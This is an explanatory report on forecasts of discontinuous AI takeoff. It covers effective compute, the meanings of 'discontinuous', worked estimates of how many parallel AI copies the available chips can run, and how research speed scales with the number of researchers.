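# Discontinuous AI takeoff through growing numbers of parallel AI systems

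## Takeoff, effective compute and what "discontinuous" means

Artificial intelligence (AI) takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating part of cognitive work, or part of AI research, to far exceeding people at it. Forecasters try to estimate how long that period would last and how capability would grow during it. A takeoff is loosely called discontinuous if capability or its growth breaks sharply with the earlier trend.

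A developer who has trained one AI system that can do research can run many parallel copies of it, each on separate work. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that soon after AI can fully automate AI research, developers could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. If these automated researchers improve AI software, the same chips can run more copies, which can then improve the software again.

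The idea of such a loop dates back to at least 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines than people can. Human intelligence would then fall far behind, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the argument has an implicit further step: the process has to repeat, with each system building a more capable successor. Good also expected that an ultraintelligent machine would "need to be ultraparallel", even though he granted that computer circuits might pulse a million times faster than the brain (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). He meant parallel working inside one machine, while the present-day argument adds many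 machines, or many copies on one set of chips.

A timeline forecast gives the date of a milestone, while a takeoff forecast gives the time from one milestone to a later one. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) models progress up to the superhuman AI researcher and leaves the period from there to superintelligence (AI far better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks) to takeoff models. Other forecasters measure takeoff from a much earlier point, when AI could automate a fifth of cognitive work. The same course of events can therefore yield two quite different takeoff lengths, so comparing published figures requires checking where each begins.

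Takeoff can also refer either to AI capabilities or to their effects on the world. Tom Davidson's 2023 *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes the two because either can change faster than the other. Regulation might delay the use of highly capable systems for decades, so that the economy changes slowly even though capability rises fast. Or companies might adopt each new generation of AI more quickly than the last, and the economy would then change faster than capability. Growing numbers of AI copies affect capability first, and any delays and shortages then limit their effect on the economy.

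### Effective compute and its uses

Developers can make AI more capable by using more chips or by using chips better, and effective compute puts both on one scale. Compute is the calculation that chips perform, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. Davidson's summary of the study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy gives the definition:

effective compute = software × physical compute

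"Software" here stands for the efficiency of the algorithms. If a 2025 training method gets from one FLOP what a 2020 method got from ten, each 2025 FLOP counts as ten. For the largest training run of the day, the formula expands to:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

Because the three terms multiply, their continuously compounded growth rates add. The *Takeoff speeds report* works through a case in which spending grows at 30% a year, FLOP per dollar at 40% and software at 40%, for a total of 110%. A millionfold rise in effective compute then takes ln(1,000,000) ÷ 1.10, or about 12.6 years. If spending and chip quality stayed fixed, software improving at the same 40% would need ln(1,000,000) ÷ 0.40, or about 35 years, to produce the same rise. A quick takeoff on a fixed stock of chips therefore requires software progress to speed up severalfold, and the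 parallel copies would have to produce that speed-up.

Effective compute is less well defined than its formula suggests. Showing that algorithms have become twice as efficient requires comparing two systems of equal capability, which in turn requires a test of capability. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which revises a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, acknowledges this and adds that a single figure for training compute is becoming a less reliable guide to what a system can do. It therefore ties effective compute to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, so that each tenfold rise in effective compute adds the same number of points. Davidson's framework also assumes that, with enough compute, the algorithms of 2020 could have produced human-level AI. Effective compute therefore can't measure an advance that no amount of extra compute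 could have replaced.

Developers use compute in three ways. Training compute goes into making a system and largely determines which tasks the system can do. Inference compute, also called runtime compute, goes into running the finished system and determines how many copies can work at once and how fast. Experiment compute goes into testing new ideas, for instance by training small models to see whether a change to an algorithm helps. All three draw on the same chips, so a laboratory that uses more chips to run AI researchers has fewer for the experiments they propose.

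Davidson's report defines its terms to separate training an AI from running it. If an AI could do half of all cognitive tasks but there were only enough inference compute to run one copy, it would count as able to *perform* those tasks but not to *automate* them, because one copy cannot replace the workforce. Davidson's model treats the chips used for experiments in software research as economists treat machines and equipment in a factory. Without those chips, even a very large number of AI workers would make only limited progress.

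AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* divides the uses of compute a little differently, into searching for a design, training a system and running it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work people can.) AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for its bearing on AI, supposes that searching takes far more compute than training, and training far more than running. If so, a developer whose search succeeded would already own enough chips to run a vast number of copies. This is the simplest reason to expect many copies to appear at once, though people dispute whether that would be a jump in capability.

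### More copies, faster copies, better copies

AI labour can grow in number, speed and quality. A developer with a fixed amount of inference compute can to some extent trade number against speed. Suppose a set of chips can run either 10,000 copies at human pace or 1,000 copies at ten times human pace. Both arrangements deliver the same amount of work per day, and would finish 10,000 unrelated tasks of equal length in the same time. But if a project has forty steps that each depend on the result of the previous one, the fast copies finish it in a tenth of the time, because the extra slow copies can't work on later steps in advance.

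Much research work is sequential in this way. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that more chips let a laboratory run more streams of experiments in parallel, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each stream. A workforce a thousand times larger could still have to wait for one long training run to end.

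More capable AI copies get more done per hour, regardless of how many are running. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) focuses on research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from their results. If compute for experiments is scarce, adding a thousand coders helps little, but choosing better experiments still helps. The group expects that if AI progress ever sustains its own acceleration without more chips, improvements in research taste will be the main cause.

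Trammell observes that in most models of AI improving itself, progress comes mainly from a larger population of researchers. One reason is that the mathematics is easier. If the stock of chips is held constant, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of copies, and modellers don't have to define what it would mean for a researcher to become twice as intelligent. Ord remarks that such a model describes a "labour explosion" more than an intelligence explosion, and regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors cleverer. The rest of this report focuses on the number of copies and discusses speed and quality where they change the answer.

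### Fast and discontinuous are different properties

"Fast" describes how long takeoff lasts, while "discontinuous" describes the shape of its path. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* lists the philosopher Nick Bostrom's classes, which are based on the clock time from roughly human-level AI to a strongly superintelligent system: minutes to days is fast, months or years is moderate, and decades or centuries is slow. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* illustrates how a path can be continuous but steep with the face of Mount Everest, where any two points a millimetre apart are at almost the same height, yet skiing down would be dangerous. In *On Discontinuous and Fast Takeoff*, niplav (2024) similarly interprets Davidson's central estimate of about three years as fast but not very discontinuous. A takeoff could also be discontinuous but slow, if capability jumped overnight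 and then grew gradually for forty years.

People who argue about takeoff combine these properties in different ways. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map the disagreements over AI risk, says that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expects both a sudden leap around human-level AI and an intelligence explosion, while the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects the explosion without the leap. It says that the economist Robin Hanson expects neither, but still foresees a world economy that doubles every few weeks or months. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* classifies Hanson's view, which doesn't include a sudden leap, as "slow" takeoff, but notes that he did not expect AI capabilities to grow slowly.

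The word "discontinuous" has at least three senses, and a small numerical example shows how much they differ. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, of August 2026, put the Epoch Capabilities Index at 161 and its rise at 15 points a year. The example uses those figures for year 0, and its figures for later years are invented for illustration.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
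| Earlier trend | 161 | 176 | 191 | 206 | 221 |
| Jump | 161 | 176 | 251 | 266 | 281 |
| Bend | 161 | 176 | 191 | 236 | 281 |
| Singular growth | 161 | 176 | 197 | 233 | no finite value |

A jump is an almost instantaneous rise in capability to far above what the earlier trend predicted. In the example, a new system scores 251 in year 2, when the trend predicted 191, and progress then resumes at 15 points a year. AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same improvement, which here is 60 ÷ 15, or four years. The group found a real jump of similar size in computer chess, where a rise in 2007 was worth a little over five years. Far larger jumps have happened but are rare. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) lists ten events across all of technology that were clearly worth more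 than a century of earlier progress on some interesting measure, along with 53 smaller or less certain ones.

Counting in years means that the choice of scale hardly matters. The trend would have reached 251 in year 6, so the new system came four years early whether one plots the index or the effective compute behind it. Choosing the trend is harder, and AI Impacts acknowledges using judgement there. The group also excludes any measure that starts from zero. When a manufacturer sells the first scooter of a new brand, for example, the number of those scooters rises by infinitely many years' worth of past progress, even though the sale is unimportant. The same objection applies to the number of AI systems working as researchers. A rise from zero to a million would not by itself show that anyone's capability had jumped. To show that, some broader quantity that people were already improving,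 such as the pace of AI research, would have to depart from its trend.

A bend is a sudden change in the rate of progress, with no break in the level. In the table, the index passes smoothly through 191 in year 2 and then gains 45 points a year instead of 15. By year 4 it reaches 281, as it does with the jump. An observer who took one reading just before the jump and the next at year 4 could not tell the two cases apart, because the readings would be 191 and then 281 in both. The cases differ in when the extra capability arrives and in how much warning there is, since after a bend there is a year in which the index has risen only part of the way.

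Writers often don't distinguish between a jump in a trend and a bend in it. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* defines a discontinuity as a very large and sudden jump, but then explains it as a much quicker rate of improvement than the trend implied, which would also fit a steep bend. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* reports a related difficulty with defining continuous takeoff as progress in line with extrapolation. Technology advanced much faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth, so a careful extrapolation in 1800 would have been wrong about the following century, although no single invention jumped above the trend. A description of a bend also needs to specify which rate changed. A straight line in index points is already exponential growth in effective compute, so it would seem to bend upwards continually on a chart of raw effective compute.

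Singular growth reaches infinity at a finite date in the model. In the last row of the table, every further 15 points take three quarters as long as the 15 before. The first 15 take a year, the next 15 nine months, and the 15 after that a little under seven months. These intervals add up to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.75), or four years, so the index passes every finite level before the four years are over. (The score at year *t* is 161 + 15 × ln(1 − *t*/4) ÷ ln 0.75.) The curve has no jump and no single date on which it bends. AI Impacts says that a feedback loop of this sort is not strictly a discontinuity, because each step is only slightly quicker than the last, though the effect might be much the same for people living through it.

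In the middle of that row, a forecaster fitting curves to annual readings could mistake singular growth for ordinary progress at year 2, halfway through, and for a mere change of pace at year 3, with a year to go. At year 2 the singular curve is 6 points above the old trend, well within the range of one good or bad model release. At year 3 it is 3 points below the bend.

Ord doubts that anybody in the field expects capability to become infinite. He treats the date at which a model predicts infinite capability as a sign that the model must stop fitting at some earlier point, when a limit it left out takes over. Such a model can still be good if it describes a large range of capability before it fails. Some curves outpace every exponential and accelerate forever without a vertical asymptote, so they are not singular.

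### What the forecasters' yardsticks can detect

Nobody can observe "takeoff" directly, so forecasters choose a start and a finish that they can define. Three yardsticks are in common use:

- Davidson's time from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate 100%.
- The AI Futures Project's time from an Automated Coder, which can take over all of an AI company's coding, to superintelligence.
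- Christiano's test of whether world output completes a doubling in four years before it first doubles in one year.

Davidson weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020, and counts it as automatable only if organisations could profitably hand it over to AI within a year of making that a priority. Under this weighting, 20% of tasks corresponds to roughly $10 trillion a year, according to Open Philanthropy's summary. Since automating a task means replacing everyone who does it, the measure depends on the number of AI copies as well as their ability. It gives the time AI takes to go from 20% to 100%, which reveals little about the shape of the curve. A few days would suggest a jump, but three years would be consistent with a jump, a bend or the early part of a singular curve, unless the forecaster also reported when AI passed 40%, 60% and 80%. The measure also can't capture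 singular growth that happens after 100%. Davidson's own model could not have produced a jump from a sudden insight, because it assumes that capability improves continuously with research effort. Davidson adjusted the final probabilities by eye to allow for what the model left out.

The AI Futures Project's definition of takeoff begins later and ends much later. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives a more precise definition of the starting point, the Automated Coder, which is reached when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The endpoint is an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. Milestones in between include an AI that can replace every human researcher at the company. Having several dates instead of two makes acceleration visible,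 and the group uses its model to check whether each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before. A run towards a singularity would show this pattern, but a limited burst of acceleration would begin the same way. A jump would appear as two or more milestones arriving almost together. The weakest part is the upper end of the scale, where the group calls its conversion from research ability to general ability very rough.

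Christiano's test detects abrupt changes in the growth rate of world output, even if output itself never jumps. If output has been doubling every 24 years and then begins to double every year, the takeoff counts as fast because no four-year doubling came first. Growth that reaches infinity in a finite time can still count as slow. If each doubling takes half as long as the last (24 years, 12, 6, 3, 1.5 and so on), the doubling times sum to 48 years, at which point output in the model is infinite, but a four-year doubling is complete well before the first one-year doubling begins. AI Impacts looked for historical cases in which world output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found only one between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, another between 10,000 and 4000 BC.

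A jump in AI capability might not show up in world output. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives the example of going from 100 billion to 1 trillion human-level AIs, which might increase output by much less than a factor of two, because building a house takes physical equipment that more thinking can't replace. Economic effects may also appear long after dangerous capabilities do. For these reasons Davidson relies mainly on measures of capability, though most of them are not straightforward to apply.

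## Counting how many AI systems can run at once

To estimate how many copies of an AI could run at once, forecasters divide the computing power available for inference by the computing power that one copy needs:

number of copies = compute available for inference ÷ compute needed per copy

Both quantities are in FLOP per second. Most forecasters assume that the AI will be a language model, which reads and writes text in tokens (pieces of words, averaging about three quarters of an English word). The compute that one copy needs then depends on how much calculation each token takes and on how fast the copy works:

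compute needed per copy = FLOP per token × tokens per second

Published estimates range from about 100,000 copies to 3 trillion, partly because people disagree about future AI and partly because they count different things. A figure may be the number of copies running at one moment, the number of copies that each run for a year, or the number of human workers whose output the copies would match.

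### Davidson's count for GPT-4

In an interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Tom Davidson on How Quickly AI Could Automate the Economy* (2023), Davidson estimated that OpenAI could run about 300,000 copies of GPT-4, then its best model, on the chips that had trained it. The developer still has those chips when training ends, so the size of the training run indicates how much compute is available for inference. The calculation goes as follows:

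1. Training GPT-4 took about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
2. Training lasted about 115 days, or 9.9 million seconds, so the chips delivered about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.
3. A language model needs roughly two FLOP per parameter to produce one token. (Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts.) Davidson put GPT-4 at about 500 billion parameters, which makes 10¹² FLOP per token.
4. The chips could therefore produce 3 × 10¹⁸ ÷ 10¹², or 3 million, tokens per second.
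5. If each copy produces 10 tokens per second, 300,000 copies can run at once.

Davidson chose a pace a little faster than human thought. A lower estimate of GPT-4's training compute, 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would give 200,000 copies with the other figures unchanged. The calculation also treats the chips as equally fast in training and inference. In practice, they usually do much less arithmetic per second when generating text, because they spend time waiting for data from memory.

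### Why bigger training runs allow more copies

OpenAI had not published GPT-4's parameter count, so Davidson inferred it from a rule that DeepMind researchers found in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla. To get the best model from a fixed training budget, a developer should increase the parameters and the training data in the same proportion, keeping about 20 tokens of data for each parameter. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, three times as much as running the model, because the chips also have to work out how to adjust each parameter. For a model with *N* parameters, this gives:

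training compute = 6 × *N* × 20*N* = 120*N*²

running cost per token = 2*N*

Setting 120*N*² equal to 3 × 10²⁵ gives the 500 billion parameters in step 3. Under the two formulas, the number of copies rises with scale because a model with ten times the parameters takes 100 times the compute to train but only ten times the compute to run. If the training run lasts as long as before, the developer needs 100 times the computing power and can afterwards run ten times as many copies. The number of copies therefore grows in proportion to the square root of training compute. Davidson extrapolated on this basis from 300,000 copies of GPT-4 to 3 million of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6, assuming that each generation would have ten times the parameters and ten times the data of the previous one.

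The same result can be reached without knowing the model's size. Running a model takes a third as much computation per token as training it, so chips that trained a model on *D* tokens can generate 3*D* tokens in the same time. By the Chinchilla rule, GPT-4 would have been trained on 10 trillion tokens. Its chips could then generate 30 trillion tokens in 115 days, or 3 million a second, as before. The number of copies also depends on the length of the training run, because a developer who spread the same training over 230 days would need only half as many chips and could run only half as many copies afterwards.

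Developers have departed from the rule, mostly by building models that need less compute to run than it predicts. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the actual GPT-5, released in 2025, uses 50 to 300 billion parameters for each token, and so needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. The GPT-5 in Davidson's extrapolation would have needed 10 trillion, 17 to 100 times as much.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had allowed for such savings in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* by assuming that the compute needed to run the best model stays roughly flat. Suppose effective compute for training rises 10,000-fold, with 100-fold from more chips and 100-fold from better algorithms. By the square-root rule alone, the new model would need 100 times as much compute to run. But if the better algorithms save as much in running a model as in training it, they cancel that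 increase, and 100 times the chips can run 100 times as many copies. Without the better algorithms, effective compute would rise only 100-fold, each copy would need ten times as much compute, and the same chips could run only ten times as many copies as before.

If software improvements reduce the compute needed to run an AI as much as the compute needed to train it, the number of copies of the newest AI that can run at once grows with the square root of effective compute in both cases. After a 100-fold improvement in software, a developer with a fixed stock of chips could therefore run 100 times as many copies of the old AI, or train a more capable successor and run ten times as many copies of it.

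The assumption that savings carry over between training and inference is only approximately true, because some methods help with only one of them. Market prices suggest that the total saving is large. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Because that figure is for a fixed level of performance, it is a much better guide to how quickly copies of last year's AI could multiply than to how quickly copies of this year's could.

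### Larger counts and their units

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that by about 2027 the chips used to train a powerful AI could run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He based the speed estimate on existing systems, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. A million copies working at those speeds would read and write as many words as 10 million to 100 million people. Aschenbrenner estimated many millions of copies, perhaps equivalent to 100 million people, and expected them to become at least ten times faster soon after.

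Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had suggested in 2022 that the computing power used to create the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. This is a count of copy-years. If the training took only three months, the same chips would need only three months to deliver that much compute again, so they could run four times as many copies, for three months each. Figures of this size come out if training takes 10³⁰ FLOP and a copy runs on 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, since a year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds:

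10³⁰ ÷ (10¹⁴ × 3.2 × 10⁷) ≈ 300 million copy-years

In one case in Davidson's 2023 takeoff study, developers could run about 3 trillion copies of a human-level AI for a year. The AI in this case takes 10³⁶ FLOP to train, some 30 billion times as much as GPT-4, but only 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to run, and developers use another 10³⁶ FLOP for AI software research during the year. The count is so high because training takes an extreme amount of compute and running takes fairly little. The figure doesn't apply to a forecast in which human-level AI arrives with a training run a few hundred times the size of GPT-4's.

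### Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI

Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, asked how many human workers OpenAI's chips could match on the tasks that its AI could already do. Their median answer was 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. (The study's abstract gives "tens of millions", but the calculation itself has the lower median.)

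The study first estimates, in two ways, how many tokens OpenAI could produce in a day. The first estimate uses press reports to put the company's chips at the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit, with about 44% of them (480,000) running models for users (inference). At full speed and 8-bit precision, 480,000 H100s would perform roughly 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP a day. The study assumes that inference achieves only 5% to 30% of this theoretical maximum, and settles on around 10²⁵ FLOP a day. At 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, that gives between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day.

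The other estimate was based on actual use. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day, which at 4,000 tokens each is 16 trillion tokens. Use by outside software might add a quarter, for a total of 20 trillion. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. Google reported processing 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or about 32 trillion a day.

Epoch AI then converted tokens into workers, again using two methods. The first assumed that people think at about 380 words a minute. An eight-hour day then contains some 240,000 tokens, so 19 trillion tokens match about 80 million workers. But a token from GPT-5 may achieve less than a token's worth of human thought. The second method therefore used software tasks from METR, which measures how long people take to do the tasks it sets for AI. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task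 that took a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day of human work takes between 800,000 and 8 million tokens, and OpenAI's chips match between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. The final median estimate of 7 million workers is near the middle of this range and far below the 80 million from the first method.

An older method compares chips with the brain instead of counting tokens. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. At that rate, OpenAI's 10²⁵ FLOP a day, or 1.16 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second, would be enough for about 116,000 brains. Epoch AI describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million workers, but the ratio is only about 60. Even 60 is too high, because the workers have eight-hour days and the artificial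 brains would run day and night. The 116,000 brains would therefore equal about 350,000 workers, which lowers the ratio to 20.

The remaining gap comes mostly from different assumptions about how much computation thinking takes. At the human rate of 380 words a minute, GPT-5 would need roughly 1 to 5 trillion FLOP per second, at most about a two-hundredth of Carlsmith's figure for the brain. It loses much of that advantage because it needs more tokens than a person to do the same work. The brain method would still be useful for an AI that works quite differently from today's language models, but for AI like GPT-5, measured tokens per task are better evidence.

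A separate calculation in a personal newsletter came fairly close to Epoch AI's median. Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, estimated that one H100 can do an hour of expert labour in half an hour, or two hours of labour per chip-hour, on tasks that current models can solve. Epoch AI's median is about five hours per chip-hour, since 480,000 chips running for 24 hours provide 56 million hours of work.

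### How many tokens make a day's work

The number of tokens assumed to equal one person's work affects the answer more than almost anything else in the calculation. Aschenbrenner assumed that a person's inner monologue runs at 100 tokens a minute, much slower than Epoch AI's figure. At the other extreme, *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) equates one worker with an AI agent producing 100 tokens a *second* during office hours, and estimates that all the world's chips could support 6.8 million workers in early 2026. The table applies each rate to the same 19 trillion tokens a day.

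| Basis for one worker | Tokens per eight-hour day | Workers matched by 19 trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner: 100 tokens a minute | 48,000 | 396 million |
| Epoch AI: thinking at 380 words a minute | 240,000 | 79 million |
| Davidson: 10 tokens a second | 288,000 | 66 million |
| METR's tasks, low end | 800,000 | 24 million |
| *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*: 100 tokens a second | 2.9 million | 6.6 million |
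| METR's tasks, high end | 8 million | 2.4 million |

The same chips thus match anywhere from 2.4 million to 396 million people. The rates based on human thought or speech assume that a token of AI output is worth a token of human thought, when it can be worth more or less depending on the task. GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest, but it needed several times more on METR's software tasks. A forecaster interested in AI research should therefore use the number of tokens per research task, which might differ from the figures for both translation and software.

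The table also shows that the conversion can't explain every disagreement. At 100 tokens a second, OpenAI's chips alone would match about as many workers as the 2026 study found for the whole world, so the two studies must also differ greatly in how many tokens they estimate the chips produce.

### Which chips to count

Davidson counted the chips that trained the model, while Denain and colleagues counted the chips that OpenAI used to serve customers. A developer could in principle switch all its chips to running AI researchers. For OpenAI in 2025, this would have raised the number of chips from 480,000 to 1.1 million and the median count of AI systems from 7 million to about 16 million, but it would have left no chips for training or experiments.

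In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, the leading company uses only 6% of its compute for automated research at the end of 2027. That share runs about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed, because the scenario assumes big gains in algorithms and chips specialised for inference. Together, the copies think as many words as 50 million people would at normal speed. Under the same assumptions, all of the company's compute would match more than 800 million people.

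The developer could also rent chips from others. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If one company had an AI that could do any job a remote worker can, it would earn more from each chip than most other users and could outbid them. It might then run many times more AI systems than its own chips support. Long-term contracts would slow this down, and a government worried about theft might forbid the company from running its AI on other people's machines. A count based on one company's chips is therefore most useful for the first months, before the company has had time to rent or build more.

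Counts also go out of date quickly. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total AI chip capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that rate continued, a forecast for 2028 based on 2026 capacity would be too low by a factor of about 11.

### Memory limits and the 2026 count

Counting FLOP leaves out memory, which often limits inference more than arithmetic does. To produce a token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory. Many copies can share each fetch, so running them together is efficient. But each copy needs its own KV cache, a store of intermediate results for the text it has read, which takes up memory for as long as the copy is using that text.

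Suppose a group of chips has 1,000 gigabytes of memory and the parameters occupy 400. If each copy's cache takes 5 gigabytes, 120 copies fit. If the copies take on longer projects and each cache grows to 20 gigabytes, only 30 fit, although the chips can do as many FLOP as before.

Memory also limits how freely a developer can trade the number of copies for speed. Making each copy run very fast usually means letting fewer copies share each fetch from memory, so the chips produce fewer tokens in total. A cluster that runs a million copies at human speed might therefore run fewer than 20,000 at 50 times that speed.

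Caching saves computation, because a copy doesn't have to process a cached text again. For this reason, *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* assumes that reading takes almost no computation. That may be reasonable, but the caches still need memory. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, reported that agents are mostly rereading what they have already seen, and that their caches are adding to a shortage of memory.

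Rereading also makes total token counts misleading. On OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many AI models, agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens and people for 1.4 trillion. Google's monthly total reached 3.2 quadrillion tokens in May 2026, more than three times its July 2025 total (PitchBook, 2026). Dividing such totals by the tokens in a human workday would count a good deal of rereading as new work.

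In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) compared chips by their memory and the links between chips as well as by FLOP. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold, so a forecaster who tracked only FLOP would have missed more than half of the increase.

Epoch AI's newer and larger count also starts from memory. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI found that the four largest chip designers already used over 90% of the world supply by value in 2025. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) projected shipments of this memory from 2025 through 2027, calculated how many GB300s (a recent Nvidia chip) it could equip, and multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run. An agent here means one continuously running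 session of a model. They estimated that 33 to 171 million agents could run at once if they all used the best models. A week has 168 hours and a full-time job takes 40, so the agents would work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees.

The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model that needs less compute. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, calls this the upper bound. The choice of model changes the number of agents by a factor of 11 to 58, and a developer who wants AI to do difficult research may not be able to use DeepSeek V4 Pro.

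These agents are not directly comparable with the 7 million workers of 2025, because Li and Bye count the hours that sessions could run on the whole world's new chips, regardless of how much work a session does in an hour, while Denain and colleagues count the human workdays that one company's chips could match. A developer that owned a tenth of the world's new chips and used 44% of those for inference could run about 1.5 to 7.5 million sessions of the best models at once. Delays in building data centres could postpone this.

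### Tasks the AI cannot do

These calculations apply only to work that the AI can do. Denain and colleagues stress that OpenAI could not have taken over the jobs of 7 million people in 2025, because those jobs include tasks that the AI would fail at however much compute it used. For such tasks, the number of researcher-equivalents is zero.

Which tasks an AI can do also depends partly on compute, since an AI can often do harder tasks if it uses more tokens. The first population of fully capable AI researchers could therefore be much smaller than the usual counts suggest. As Davidson noted in a 2023 study, developers may first automate every task by using enormous amounts of inference compute on each one, and at that stage the AI workforce could be smaller than the human one.

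Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies have only about 10,000 employees between them, not all of them researchers. If OpenAI had given automated researchers 6% of its compute, the share in the AI 2027 scenario, instead of the 44% used to get the count of 7 million, the median would have fallen to about 950,000 researcher-equivalents and the low end of the interval to about 55,000. Even the low end is more than five times the companies' combined workforce, so the uncertainty about chips, memory and human tokens hardly affects whether AI researchers would outnumber human ones.

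The number of tokens needed per task is uncertain, and a higher number could reverse that result. If the first AI able to do all of a researcher's work needed 1,000 times as many tokens per task as GPT-5 needs on the tasks it can do, the 950,000 would shrink to 950. The developer would then have only a modest number of automated researchers until inference became more efficient or it got more chips.

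## Converting more parallel researchers into faster research

A laboratory that grows from 1,000 human researchers to a million researcher-equivalents will not make progress 1,000 times as fast. Some of the newcomers will repeat each other's work, and others will have to wait for results that nobody has produced yet. Most takeoff models estimate the speed-up with a formula that economists developed for human research:

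dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

- *A* is the level of the technology. For AI software, it can stand for how efficiently algorithms use compute. The rate at which *A* improves is dA/dt.
- *L* is the number of researchers working at once.
- λ, the duplication exponent, determines how strongly progress responds to *L*. At λ = 1, doubling the researchers doubles the rate of improvement. At lower values, duplication and waiting use up part of the added effort.
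- β, the difficulty exponent, determines how quickly new improvements become harder to find as *A* rises.
- δ is a constant that sets the units. It cancels out when a forecaster compares two workforces at the same level of technology.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the technology's growth rate, δ × L^λ ÷ A^β, which is what forecasters usually mean by the pace of progress. If β = 1, every doubling of *A* halves the pace unless more researchers join.

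The formula comes from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones. Earlier growth models had in effect set λ to 1 and β to 0, so that doubling the number of researchers would permanently double the growth rate of technology. Jones pointed out that the number of American scientists and engineers doing research had risen about fivefold since 1950, yet productivity growth had not sped up. He therefore let both exponents vary. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to AI software and notes that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed far more researchers to maintain the same rate of progress.

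### How much λ matters

At λ = 0.5, the pace rises with the square root of the number of researchers, so 100 times the researchers give 10 times the pace. The same increase gives only 4 times the pace at λ = 0.3, and 40 times at λ = 0.8. The table shows the results for other workforce sizes.

| | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace with 10 times the researchers | 2.0× | 3.2× | 6.3× | 10× |
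| Pace with 100 times the researchers | 4.0× | 10× | 40× | 100× |
| Pace with 1,000 times the researchers | 7.9× | 32× | 251× | 1,000× |
| Researchers needed for 10 times the pace | 2,154× | 100× | 18× | 10× |

Errors in counting copies matter less when λ is low. The estimates of how many workers the same chips could run go from 2.4 million to 396 million, a 165-fold range. This becomes a 13-fold range in the pace of research at λ = 0.5, and less than a fivefold one at λ = 0.3. With a workforce 1,000 times larger, research is 32 times faster at λ = 0.8 than at λ = 0.3, so a better estimate of λ may improve a forecast more than a better count would.

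These speed-ups apply at the moment the workforce grows. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, a laboratory that expands its workforce 100-fold and then keeps it constant starts at 10 times its old pace. Once *A* has risen tenfold, it is back to its old pace. To stay above that pace, it needs more researchers, which better AI software could supply.

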